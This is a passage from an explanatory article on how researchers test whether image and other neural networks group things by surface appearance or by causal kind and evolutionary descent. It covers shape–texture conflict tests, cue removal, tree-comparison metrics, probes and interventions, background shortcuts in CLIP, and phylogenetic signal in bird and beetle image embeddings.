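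The pictures may also be unfair. Kim and colleagues measured how much people agreed about what they saw, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but 0.29 for the textures, so many textures were hard to identify. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture takes up much more of each picture than the shape does, which favours texture regardless of the network's bias.

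Even a well-built conflict test shows only which cue a model follows when appearance and kind disagree. A model that always follows appearance in such tests might still be able to use kind when appearance doesn't help.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues prefer to suppress each cue in turn and measure how much accuracy falls. A silhouette, for example, keeps an animal's shape but removes its texture and colour. This gives each cue its own score without putting cues in conflict.

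However, accuracy may fall just because the altered picture is unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes and outlines before using images with conflicting cues, and noted that networks perform poorly on any image unlike those they were trained on. One remedy is to train a new network on the altered pictures. In *The Phantom of the Elytra*, Hunt and Pedersen (2025) did this with rove beetles, training separate networks on full pictures, silhouettes and mathematical descriptions of the outline. This measures how much a network can learn from a silhouette, but not what a network trained on full pictures uses.

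Removing a cue can also fail to reveal that the model relies on it. A network might score 95% on intact pictures, 94% without texture, 93% without shape and 10% without either. Either cue is enough on its own, so a researcher who removed only texture would wrongly conclude that the network ignores it. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to remove the cues together as well as separately.

### Comparing a model's distances with a tree

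If the kinds are defined by descent, researchers can compare the model's embedding with an evolutionary tree. The toy network described earlier gives each animal a shape number and an ancestry number, placing the dolphin at (9, 3), the shark at (9, 0) and the cow at (1, 3). A ray, a flat-bodied relative of the shark, can be added at (4, 0). In a simplified tree, the dolphin and cow lineages split halfway between the root and the present, as did the shark and ray lineages. If the root is one unit of time ago, these two pairs are each 1 apart on the tree and all other pairs are 2 apart.

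| Pair | Distance on the tree | Distance in the whole embedding | Distance by ancestry number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| dolphin, cow | 1 | 8.0 | 0 |
| shark, ray | 1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| dolphin, shark | 2 | 3.0 | 3 |
| cow, ray | 2 | 4.2 | 3 |
| dolphin, ray | 2 | 5.8 | 3 |
| cow, shark | 2 | 8.5 | 3 |

The simplest comparison is a distance correlation. It ranks the six pairs from closest to farthest, once on the tree and once in the embedding, and correlates the two rankings. The result is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here the whole embedding scores −0.21, while the ancestry number alone scores 1.

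Neuroscientists and AI researchers use the same method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare networks with brains and with each other. Its results depend heavily on which items the researchers choose. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) examined the method using speech models and vowels, because the acoustic arrangement of vowels is known independently of any model. Trained models captured that arrangement better than simple sound measurements did, by 0.0545, but switching to a different set of vowels of the same size changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of vowels made no measurable difference. The choice of species could matter as much. If the sample includes no convergent species, a model that groups species by appearance may match the tree almost as well as one that tracks descent.

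*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also warns that raw similarity scores can be biased when there are few items and many dimensions. Pairs of species are not independent observations either, since moving one species changes its distance to every other. Researchers therefore shuffle the species names many times and check how often the shuffled names produce a correlation as high as the real one.

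A second method is to build a tree from the embedding distances, for example with neighbor-joining, and compare it with the reference tree. Each internal branch of a tree splits the species into two sets. The normalised Robinson–Foulds distance is the share of splits, counted over both trees, that appear in only one of them. It runs from 0 for identical trees to 1 for trees that share no split.

For example, the true tree of five animals might have one branch separating the dolphin and cow from the rest and another separating the shark and ray from the rest, with a lizard in the middle. If the model's tree keeps the dolphin with the cow but pairs the lizard with the ray, two of the four splits across both trees are unshared, so the distance is 0.5. If the model's tree is instead right except that the dolphin sits next to the shark, its branches separate the cow and lizard from the rest and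 the dolphin and shark from the rest. Neither split is in the true tree, so the distance is 1, even though the other four animals are placed correctly relative to one another.

*Spectral cluster supertree* describes the same weakness in larger trees, where moving a single species can produce the maximum Robinson–Foulds distance. The quartet distance, which *On the Accuracy of Language Trees* discusses alongside Robinson–Foulds, avoids this by checking every set of four species separately. In a tree of 100 species, each species appears in only 4% of those sets, so one misplaced dolphin can raise the quartet distance to at most 0.04.

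The choice of measure can change how good a result looks. Hunt and Pedersen's silhouette network produced beetle trees with a normalised Robinson–Foulds distance of 0.86, not far from the 0.99 of random trees. On the align score, which gives partial credit for similar splits, the same network scored 0.33 and random trees 0.66. Some papers therefore report several measures, as *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) does for trees built from protein models' embeddings.

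Blomberg's K needs no second tree. It measures phylogenetic signal, the degree to which related species resemble one another in some measurement. The benchmark is Brownian motion, a model in which a trait drifts up and down at random, so that species resemble each other more the longer they shared a lineage. *Exploring Phylogenetic Signal in Multivariate Phenotypes by Maximizing Blomberg's K* gives the definition:

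$$K = \frac{SS_{obs}/SS_{cor}}{E(SS_{obs}/SS_{cor})}$$

$SS_{obs}$ is the sum of the species' squared deviations from the average, and $SS_{cor}$ is that sum corrected for the resemblance that Brownian motion predicts among relatives. The denominator is the ratio expected under Brownian motion on the same tree. A K of 1 therefore means that relatives are as alike as Brownian motion predicts. They are more alike than that if K is above 1 and less alike if it is below 1.

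In the toy tree, the correction divides variation between the two pairs by 1.5 and variation within pairs by 0.5, and the expected ratio is 5/6. The ancestry number has a sum of squares of 9, all of it between pairs:

$$SS_{cor} = \frac{9}{1.5} = 6, \qquad K = \frac{9/6}{5/6} = 1.8$$

The shape number has 2.25 between pairs and 44.5 within them, because the dolphin differs so much from the cow, and the shark from the ray:

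$$SS_{cor} = \frac{2.25}{1.5} + \frac{44.5}{0.5} = 90.5, \qquad K = \frac{46.75/90.5}{5/6} \approx 0.62$$

Adding the sums for the two numbers gives a K of 0.69 for the whole embedding.

Related organisms usually look alike, so a measurement of appearance alone can have a strong phylogenetic signal. A high K therefore does not show that a model tracks descent rather than appearance. The other comparisons with a phylogenetic tree have the same limitation.

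### Surface baselines

The obvious control is to run the same test on surface features, without a trained model. Khaous and Wisniewski's trained speech models had a median correlation of 0.90 with the true arrangement of vowels. Simple measurements of the sound spectrum reached 0.85, so the models' high score is not by itself strong evidence of learning. Networks with the same designs but random weights reached 0.50 without any learning.

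Another option is to compare the embedding with two references. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* (2023) compared embedding distances between species with their distances on the evolutionary tree and with distances in measured body form. In the toy example, distances in the whole embedding correlate at −0.21 with distances on the tree but at 0.97 with distances in the shape number alone, so the shape number almost certainly dominates the embedding.

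For DNA, a common baseline counts how often each possible run of six letters occurs, which gives 4,096 counts. In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) trained a classifier on these counts alone for tasks such as finding stretches of DNA that control genes, then added a model's embedding to the counts. Accuracy should rise if the embedding contributes useful information beyond the counts. On average, it rose for only two of the five models.

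They also rearranged DNA sequences while keeping all 4,096 counts the same. A classifier that uses only the counts must give the same answer before and after, so a change in the answer shows that the model responds to order. That response may not be useful, however. For one model, accuracy fell when they shuffled the sequences, yet its embedding performed no better than the counts.

Comparing a model with a baseline can rule out only the features the baseline contains. A model that beats a baseline of six-letter run counts may be using runs of eight letters. If the baseline does as well as the model, the model may still have learned something deeper, but the comparison is no evidence that it has. Telling the two apart is especially hard with DNA, because differences between letters are themselves evidence of descent.

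### Whole embeddings and fitted subspaces

The toy embedding as a whole matches the tree badly, although one of its two numbers matches it perfectly. A distance adds up squared differences over every dimension, so the dimensions that vary most dominate the sum. In the toy embedding, the shape number accounts for 84% of the variation. Real embeddings often behave this way for the same reason.

How much of the variation in a network's representations a feature accounts for is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, a simple sum and a complicated combination. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation and the hard one for about 5%. Someone who looked only at distances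 between representations would have concluded that the network had barely learned the hard feature. If an object's appearance is easy to compute and its causal kind is hard, distances between whole embeddings will be biased towards appearance even in a model that uses both.

The usual remedy is to fit a subspace, meaning a small set of directions chosen so that distances along them match the tree. This can overstate the match, because the tree itself was used to choose the directions. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an attempt to repeat a finding about the DNA model Evo 2, reports a rank correlation with the tree of 0.105 for the whole embedding and 0.395 for a fitted subspace. But the second figure comes from the same species used for the fitting, so it is unclear how much of the increase would hold for new ones. A fairer test holds out whole clades, so that the test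 species have no close relatives in the fitting data.

Picking out the direction with the strongest phylogenetic signal can also inflate Blomberg's K. Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, analysed a network trained to recognise bird species. K was 0.415 for the whole embedding and 2.08 along the direction with the strongest signal. When the species names were shuffled, the best direction could still reach 1.33. Sun's 2.08 is higher than that, but a K above 1 along a chosen direction is weak evidence without a comparison to the same search on shuffled data.

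Fitting a subspace is much like weighting traits in biological classification, which the pheneticists refused to do. A biologist who gives most of the weight to milk and the bones of the middle ear will group dolphins with cows. If these weights also correctly group animals that weren't used to choose them, the biologist has shown that the traits contain evidence of descent.

A model's concept depends on the weights the model applies, whereas biologists can choose whatever weights suit their purpose because the classification is theirs. If a subspace of the embedding predicts the evolutionary tree for new species, then causal kind can be recovered from the embedding, but the network's later layers may give those directions little or no weight.

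### Probes

A probe has the same limitation. Researchers must also test it on items they did not use to fit it. The Evo 2 replication had 2,458 species and 4,096 numbers for each. With more numbers than species, a linear probe can almost always separate the fitted species into any two groups, including random ones.

Even held-out accuracy can mislead, because a language probe may have memorised which words belong to which group, and the same words can recur in the held-out sentences. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes their measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its success could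 come from memorisation.

The random-label control does not rule out surface features, though, because a probe for "mammal" could pass it by detecting fur. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has already seen its test questions, therefore adds a second control, the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. For concepts of kind, researchers can also fit the probe on ordinary animals and test it on animals whose appearance conflicts with their kind.

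*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used standard statistics to find "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The paper fits a probe for whether film reviews are positive to an untrained language model, and the probe does better than chance. The words in a review affect the activations even when the weights are random, so a probe can pick up information about those words from a network that has learned nothing.

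### Interventions on activations

Researchers test whether a model uses what a probe reads by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. In the toy network, they could lower the dolphin's ancestry number from 3 to 0. The network was using that number if the output switches from "mammal" to "fish". If the output stays the same, the probe may have read something that the network does not use.

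In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) did both kinds of test on the same models. They found a direction for each group, such as "part of France", and checked whether these directions identified the group that an item belonged to. Then they subtracted "part of France" from the activations for Paris, added "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now rated Germany more likely than France. For living things, the directions in Qwen3 14B identified the right group 80% of the time, but the swap worked only 12% of the time. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect in any model, so the successful swaps were not just a result of disturbing the network.

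The two kinds of evidence can also disagree in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations that represent the objects changed the answer, even though probes could read little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

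An intervention may fail even if the model uses causal kind. The model may store the same information in several directions, or have a second pathway that takes over when the first is blocked, as when a network recognises an animal without its texture because the shape is enough. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". A sensible check is to fit a new probe after the removal. If the new probe succeeds, the model still contains the information.

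A successful intervention can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which editing activations changed the output by triggering a pathway that the network did not normally use. Networks that work differently can also produce similar distances. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed some of them to form groups of neurons specialising in particular digits. Standard similarity scores barely changed, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 98.5%. On heavily blurred images, however, the reorganised networks were right 28% of the time, compared with 32% for the others.

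### Extending a new property

Researchers can also give a model the task that Gelman and Markman gave four-year-olds. They tell a language model that a cow has an invented enzyme and that a shark lacks it, then ask about a dolphin. The enzyme has to be invented, or the model could recall the answer. Swapping which animal has the enzyme guards against a general preference for "yes". As with the children, it also matters whether the question names the dolphin's category.

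If a model does not use language, researchers can fit a small classifier to its embeddings. In the toy network, the dolphin is closer to the shark than to the cow, so a classifier that copies the nearest example will predict that the dolphin lacks the enzyme. If the researcher first discards the shape number, the cow becomes the nearest example and the classifier predicts that the dolphin has the enzyme. The embeddings contained the ancestry information both times, but the classifier extended the property by kind only after the researcher changed how the numbers were weighted. The network's own output layer might weight them differently, so researchers need to test its predictions separately.

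Tests should also vary the property, as they did for the four-year-olds. A model that extends every property by kind would get questions about weight wrong.

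## What do image models use to recognise everyday objects?

For several years the usual answer was texture. Most of the evidence came from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues showed that small patches of a photograph carry much of the information needed for this task. A network restricted to patches 9 pixels wide, far too small to contain an animal's outline, included the correct category in its top five answers for 70% of photographs. An ordinary network did so for 93%.

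A network that can use the whole picture might still rely on outlines, so the researchers turned to a conflict test.

### Shape against texture

Their 1,280 repainted pictures covered 16 everyday categories, such as cats, clocks and bottles. They used only source photographs that all four networks in the test had recognised correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on a category. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

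People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with the widely used ResNet-50 at 22.1%. When shown an image of a tabby cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three guesses was a cat. Retraining the same design on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%, so its low shape bias depended on the training data.

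### Taking the cues away

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and tested 20 people and a dozen networks. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles breaks up the overall outline. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter blurs the surface but keeps most edges, and converting to greyscale removes colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

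| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ResNet-50 coped well with smoothing but badly with shuffling. A network that recognised objects mainly by texture should do the opposite, because shuffled tiles keep their texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded that ResNet-50 relies mostly on local shape, meaning the shape of an object's parts. Better training more than doubled its score on the 6 × 6 shuffle, so this weakness isn't inherent in the design either.

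However, the comparison between 28% and 80% is not quite fair. By the paper's measurements, this kind of smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates hard edges between tiles, which were absent from the network's training images. The experiment shows that ResNet-50 needs more than texture, but it probably understates how much texture helps.

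### Why the two tests disagree

Suppose a network adds up evidence, with an object's texture counting for 3 points and its shape for 2. If a picture combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, "elephant" beats "cat" by 3 points to 2. Texture wins in every such picture, so the network's shape bias is 0%. If the picture is a cat with its texture removed, "cat" gets 2 points and everything else gets none. The network still answers correctly, so it appears not to rely on texture. Both tests describe the network correctly, but the first measures which cue wins when they conflict, while the second measures how much accuracy depends on a cue.

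The researchers also distinguish shape from texture differently. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used a surface made of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. A network that labels this surface "bottle" may be recognising the shape of a single bottle, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the human figure of 95.9% is too high, because people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. In their own experiment, the buttons showed written names.

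Kim and colleagues built a new test to avoid the flaws they found in the old one. It shows each cue separately, using ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. A model earns 1 point if the right label is its top guess, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores, so 0.5 means the two averages are equal. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old pictures but 0.49 on the new ones.

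They also deliberately damaged some networks by storing their weights with less and less numerical precision. On the old test, the networks' preference for shape seemed to rise as their accuracy fell, but the new test showed that they were getting worse at recognising both shape and texture. A high shape bias can therefore be a sign that a network has become worse at recognising texture.

Together, these experiments suggest that the older networks used both shape and texture and relied heavily on small-scale shape, but often classified a picture by its texture when the texture and outline conflicted. The claim that they recognised objects by texture alone was too strong.

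### How newer models score

Most newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and can combine information from any two of them. They also differ in how they learn. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from captioned pictures by moving each picture's embedding close to its caption's. DINOv2 learns from pictures without labels. On Kim and colleagues' new test, versions of both favoured shape. In the table above, CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

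Chatbots that accept images usually combine an image network of this sort with a language model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested such vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 on the original conflict pictures. When the models had to pick a category from a list, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's but well below people's.

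The researchers could also change a model's answers by rewording the question, for example by asking it to identify the main shape. Rewording moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. The image network evidently passes on information about both cues, and the wording affects which one the model uses to answer, much as the grouping of Goodman's luggage depends on the question.

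A different test measures how well a model recognises an arrangement of parts, without setting the arrangement against another cue. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object, such as a wolf, in one order and another object, such as an elephant, in a different order. A model scores a point only if it recognises both pictures, so local texture and local shape are not enough. With nine categories, a model that guessed would score about 1%.

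Two vision transformers of the same size had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on category labels got 24% of the pairs right, while the one trained on captions got 78%. The best of the 86 models approached human scores. DINOv2's score fell sharply when the researchers stopped each patch in the middle layers from using information from beyond its close neighbours, which suggests that the model combines distant parts of the image. Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly raised shape bias in the older test, hardly changed scores on this one.

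Silhouettes remain hard for many vision-language models. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 models on pictures reduced to a white silhouette on black. One set contained 1,160 Pokémon, cartoon creatures whose outlines often differ only in details such as horns or tails.

| Model (2025) | Full-colour pictures | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 23% |
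| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 27% |

The fall in accuracy that Baranwal and colleagues call a universal "cliff" varied widely in size. Averaged over 16 open models, accuracy fell from 41% to 6% on ordinary ImageNet categories, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on thin objects with distinctive outlines. The team shrank the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels, which may explain some of the errors. Their comparison with people is also weak. Dedicated fans recognised about 70% of the oldest Pokémon but almost none of the later ones, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 53% across all of them may well beat a typical fan's score. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*. They found that leading models were much worse than people at matching identical shapes that differed in orientation, colour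 or surroundings.

### Shape is also appearance

A preference for shape makes a model more like people, but shape is also a surface feature, so a network that relied only on outline would still group dolphins with sharks.

The surface feature a network relies on depends largely on which one predicts the labels, and that is not always shape. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite images, where fields and housing estates differ mainly in pattern, it depended more on texture. On medical images it depended more on colour, which doctors also use to diagnose many conditions.

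### Backgrounds

A photograph's background can also predict the label, even though it isn't part of the object. CLIP learned from pictures on the web, where polar bears usually appear on snow. To use it as a classifier, researchers write a caption such as "A photo of a polar bear" for each category and choose the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a test of whether CLIP relies on backgrounds to recognise animals. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they compared a background on which one version of CLIP did well with another on which it did badly. That version recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures,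 the figures were 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

The CLIP model's average accuracy was 67% on photographs with easy backgrounds and 37% on those with hard ones. This gap exaggerates the effect, because the researchers chose the backgrounds based on the same model's failures. But every other version of CLIP they tested also did worse on the hard photographs, by 9 to 24 percentage points. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data generally lost less accuracy, while adding more data did not reliably help. Networks trained on ImageNet also lost less than CLIP did, but this may only be because they use different shortcuts, since the researchers looked for backgrounds that mislead CLIP.

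Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that backgrounds explain the drop. They hid one group of similar patches at a time from CLIP and measured how much the match between picture and caption weakened, to find out whether the evidence for a wrong answer lay mostly on the animal or on the background. The background was responsible for similar shares of the errors on CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs, 6.2% and 7.3%. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The two groups of photographs also differ in more than background. A flamingo photographed against the sky, for example, is probably flying, so its pose is different.

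But the method can miss some of the background's influence. Suppose that a network normally needs snow in the image to label a polar bear "polar bear" rather than "brown bear". On grass, it labels the animal "brown bear" based on the bear's body alone. The method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although the missing snow caused the error.

Agarwal and colleagues themselves found a large effect when they changed backgrounds directly. They took objects from 33 categories and used image-editing software to place each one in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. The editing may have altered the objects slightly, but differences in pose explain this drop less easily than they explain CounterAnimal's.

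Hiding the background can also help. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used software to outline each object in a picture, then classified the main object on its own. Accuracy improved on all five of their test sets with misleading backgrounds, including CounterAnimal. One of their two ways of finding the main object used the correct label, so some of their results show what is possible rather than what would work in practice. Still, the networks could recognise many of these objects once the background was hidden.

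### Which things a network finds similar

A model's accuracy shows how often it picks the right label, but not which objects it represents as similar. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, compared networks' embeddings with people's similarity ratings. They used 120 photographs in each of six groups, such as animals, fruits and furniture. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs from the same group on a scale from 0 to 10, with ten ratings for every possible pair.

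The networks predicted these ratings fairly well. But arranging the animals by people's ratings produced distinct clusters and a tree that looked like an ordinary taxonomy, while using the best network's embedding produced neither.

They then gave each number in the embedding its own weight. If $f_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number for picture $i$, the similarity between pictures $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\, f_{ik}\, f_{jk}$$

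Setting every weight $w_k$ to 1 gives the network's original similarity. Fitting the weights to people's ratings nearly doubled the share of variation in the ratings that the embedding explained, even for pairs left out of the fitting, and recovered almost all of the taxonomy. The network had encoded which animals belong together, but other information outweighed this, as with the shape and ancestry numbers in the toy network. The right weights also depended on the kind of object, and weights fitted to fruits did not work for animals.

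In 2025 Florian Mahner and colleagues looked for the dimensions behind such similarities by analysing which of three pictures was chosen as the odd one out. In both people and a neural network, they found visual dimensions, which concern how things look, and semantic dimensions, which concern what things are. People relied mostly on the semantic dimensions, while the network relied mostly on the visual ones. That year Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported that people organise objects at several levels, from broad categories to fine distinctions, and that vision models capture some of these levels poorly. They trained one model to imitate people's judgments and used it to adjust the embeddings of other models, which then matched people better across the levels.

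These adjustments bring a model closer to human categories, which are often, but not always, a good guide to causal kinds. People's ratings also reflect what they already know about the things in the pictures. Someone who rates a dolphin as similar to a cow has probably learned that both are mammals, which may not be visible in the photographs.

### Kinds defined by how they grow

Lake and Piantadosi (2019), in *People infer recursive visual concepts from just a few examples*, avoided this problem by inventing kinds that nobody had seen before. Each kind was a figure made of lines that grew according to its own rule. In one of their rules, F is a line that can sprout, G is a line that can't, and the minus and plus signs are left and right turns. At each step, the computer replaces every F with G−G+F+G−G:

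```
Step 0:  F
Step 1:  G-G+F+G-G
Step 2:  G-G+G-G+F+G-G+G-G
```

A figure can look very different from one step to the next, although the same process produces every stage. These figures are therefore simple examples of causal kinds, and an early stage of one can look more like an unrelated figure than like its own later stages.

The researchers told 30 people that the figures were alien crystals and asked what each crystal would look like after growing further. Some people saw every earlier stage, while others saw only the start and the latest stage. Everyone chose from six pictures. One continued the crystal's own rule, and the other five showed the same starting crystal grown by different rules.

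People chose correctly 64.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance, and did about equally well whether or not they had seen every stage. AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, was right in one of 23 trials (4.4%) when its answer was the picture whose embedding was closest to that of the latest stage. Comparing pixels did better, at 30.4%.

This is good evidence that AlexNet's measure of resemblance does not capture the process that made a figure, but weaker evidence about networks in general. AlexNet had learned from photographs rather than line drawings, and the researchers used its distances without fitting weights or a probe. Newer models might do better.

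People may also have found the answer without working out the rule. Lake and Piantadosi note that choosing the picture that contains a smaller copy of the crystal would solve the task, and people can see such a copy.

In their harder second experiment, a new group had to draw the next stage by clicking on the lines that should sprout. People who had seen every earlier stage got the whole drawing right 59.9% of the time. Those who had seen only the start and the latest stage managed 24.4%, about what they would have scored by making every line sprout. People could often infer the process after watching it unfold, but rarely from its result alone. A computer program that searched for growth rules got every drawing right, though the researchers had given it the language for writing those rules. Choosing the picture closest to the latest stage by AlexNet's distances never gave a correct drawing,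 because the closest picture is always one in which nothing has grown.

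## Do models trained on pictures and sounds of animals group species by resemblance or by descent?

These models group species mostly by resemblance, although resemblance and descent often produce the same groups. Animals are a good test because biologists now work out family trees largely from DNA, which a network trained on photographs never receives, so the trees are an independent standard for judging its groups. Species that evolved the same look separately let researchers test resemblance against descent.

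### Ten thousand species of birds

Sun trained a convolutional network on a collection of 4.8 million photographs of 10,922 bird species. The network named the right species in 87.6% of the photographs held back for checking. Each species was labeled as a separate category, with no indication that two owl species are more closely related than an owl and a duck.

The network reduces a photograph to 512 numbers. To score each possible species, it multiplies these numbers by that species' own 512 weights and adds up the results. The weights therefore serve as a profile of the species' appearance. Sun measured the similarity of two species by the angle between their profiles. The average angle was 90 degrees, as it would be for random directions in a space with so many dimensions. The average was about 69 degrees for species in the same family, and also for species in the same order, which is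 a larger group.

Sun then clustered the profiles by average linkage (UPGMA), so the result is a phenogram of the world's birds. It matches standard taxonomy fairly well. In 391 of its branches, more than 85% of the species belonged to one family, and in 94 branches more than 85% belonged to one order. These branches also contained misplaced species, 474 from the wrong family and 533 from the wrong order. The true number of errors is probably higher, because Sun looked for misplaced species only in these branches. Birds have fewer than 50 orders, so the tree must also have split some orders across several branches.

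Many of the errors are cases of convergence. Tinamous are plump, ground-living birds of Central and South America, and their closest living relatives are flightless birds such as rheas, emus and kiwis. The clustering put them deep among the landfowl, the order of chickens, quails and pheasants, along with buttonquails, lyrebirds and some ground cuckoos. Swallows joined swifts, which also catch insects on the wing, and owls joined hawks and falcons, which also have hooked beaks and forward-facing eyes. In all these cases the clustering followed appearance rather than descent. The groups are still useful for some questions, since a bird's resemblance to a swift is a good guide to how it feeds.

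One of the apparent successes also follows appearance rather than descent. Ostriches, rheas, emus and kiwis formed a cluster that excluded tinamous, which can fly. Molecular trees place tinamous inside this group, so the flightless birds alone are not a clade, for the same reason that Pisces is not.

Some of the clustering may reflect how the birds were pictured rather than the birds themselves. Many extinct species ended up together, probably because their pictures showed skeletons or artists' reconstructions. Sun removed these species, along with some recently described ones that had too few photographs. Living species could also cluster because of similar backgrounds, since most photographs of swifts and swallows show them against the sky. Sun's heat maps of the image regions that most affected the output cover the birds and not their surroundings, which makes this less likely but doesn't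 rule it out.

### Does the network keep inherited and convergent likeness apart?

Sun compared the profiles with descent using a published tree of 198 species. Blomberg's K was 0.415 for the whole set of profiles and 2.08 along the direction that best matched the tree. In 999 shuffles of the species names, K for the whole set never exceeded 0.363, so the profiles contain some information about descent.

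Sun concludes that the network captured both inherited and convergent traits and "disentangled them from each other", reasoning that K would be about the same in every direction if the two were mixed together. A few directions have a much higher K than the rest.

But Sun found these directions with a method that looks for the best match to the tree, then the next best, and so on, so K will tend to start high and then fall whatever the data are like. Even with shuffled names, K for the best direction once reached 1.33, while K for the whole set was at most 0.363. The best direction's K was therefore at least 3.7 times that of the whole set in that shuffle, compared with 5 times in the real data. The gradient in the real data is steeper, but the method produces much of it by itself. Sun also infers that inherited and convergent traits are at right angles in nature, but this method always returns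 directions at right angles.

A direction that matches the evolutionary tree may also reflect convergence. The best-matching direction accounted for 32% of the variation in lifestyle, such as whether a bird lives mainly on the ground or in the air, and 25% of the variation in habitat. No other direction accounted for more of either. Convergent species tend to share these traits, but so do close relatives, so the figures don't show whether the direction reflects convergence or descent. Tinamous are related to emus but look more like quails, so a researcher could help settle the question by fitting the direction without tinamous and their relatives, then checking whether tinamous fall nearer to emus or to quails.

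When researchers have separated the two kinds of information, they have trained the network to do it. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* describes a network that encodes each picture of a fish in two parts. Training pushes one part to identify the fish's branch at four levels of the family tree. A second network is trained to identify the same branches from the other part, and training adjusts the encoding to make it fail. Sun's network was not given the family tree, and its training did not reward separating the two kinds of information. The evidence shows that descent can partly be recovered from its profiles, but not that the network distinguishes a trait shared through ancestry from one that evolved twice.

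### Beetles in silhouette

A network might learn a measure of similarity that works only for the species it was trained on. Hunt and Pedersen tested for this with museum photographs of 215 species of rove beetle from three subfamilies. They trained the network on one subfamily, used another to monitor training, and built trees for the third, which was new to the network. They trained it without the family tree, by repeatedly taking two pictures of one species and one of another and adjusting the weights to bring the matching pair closer together.

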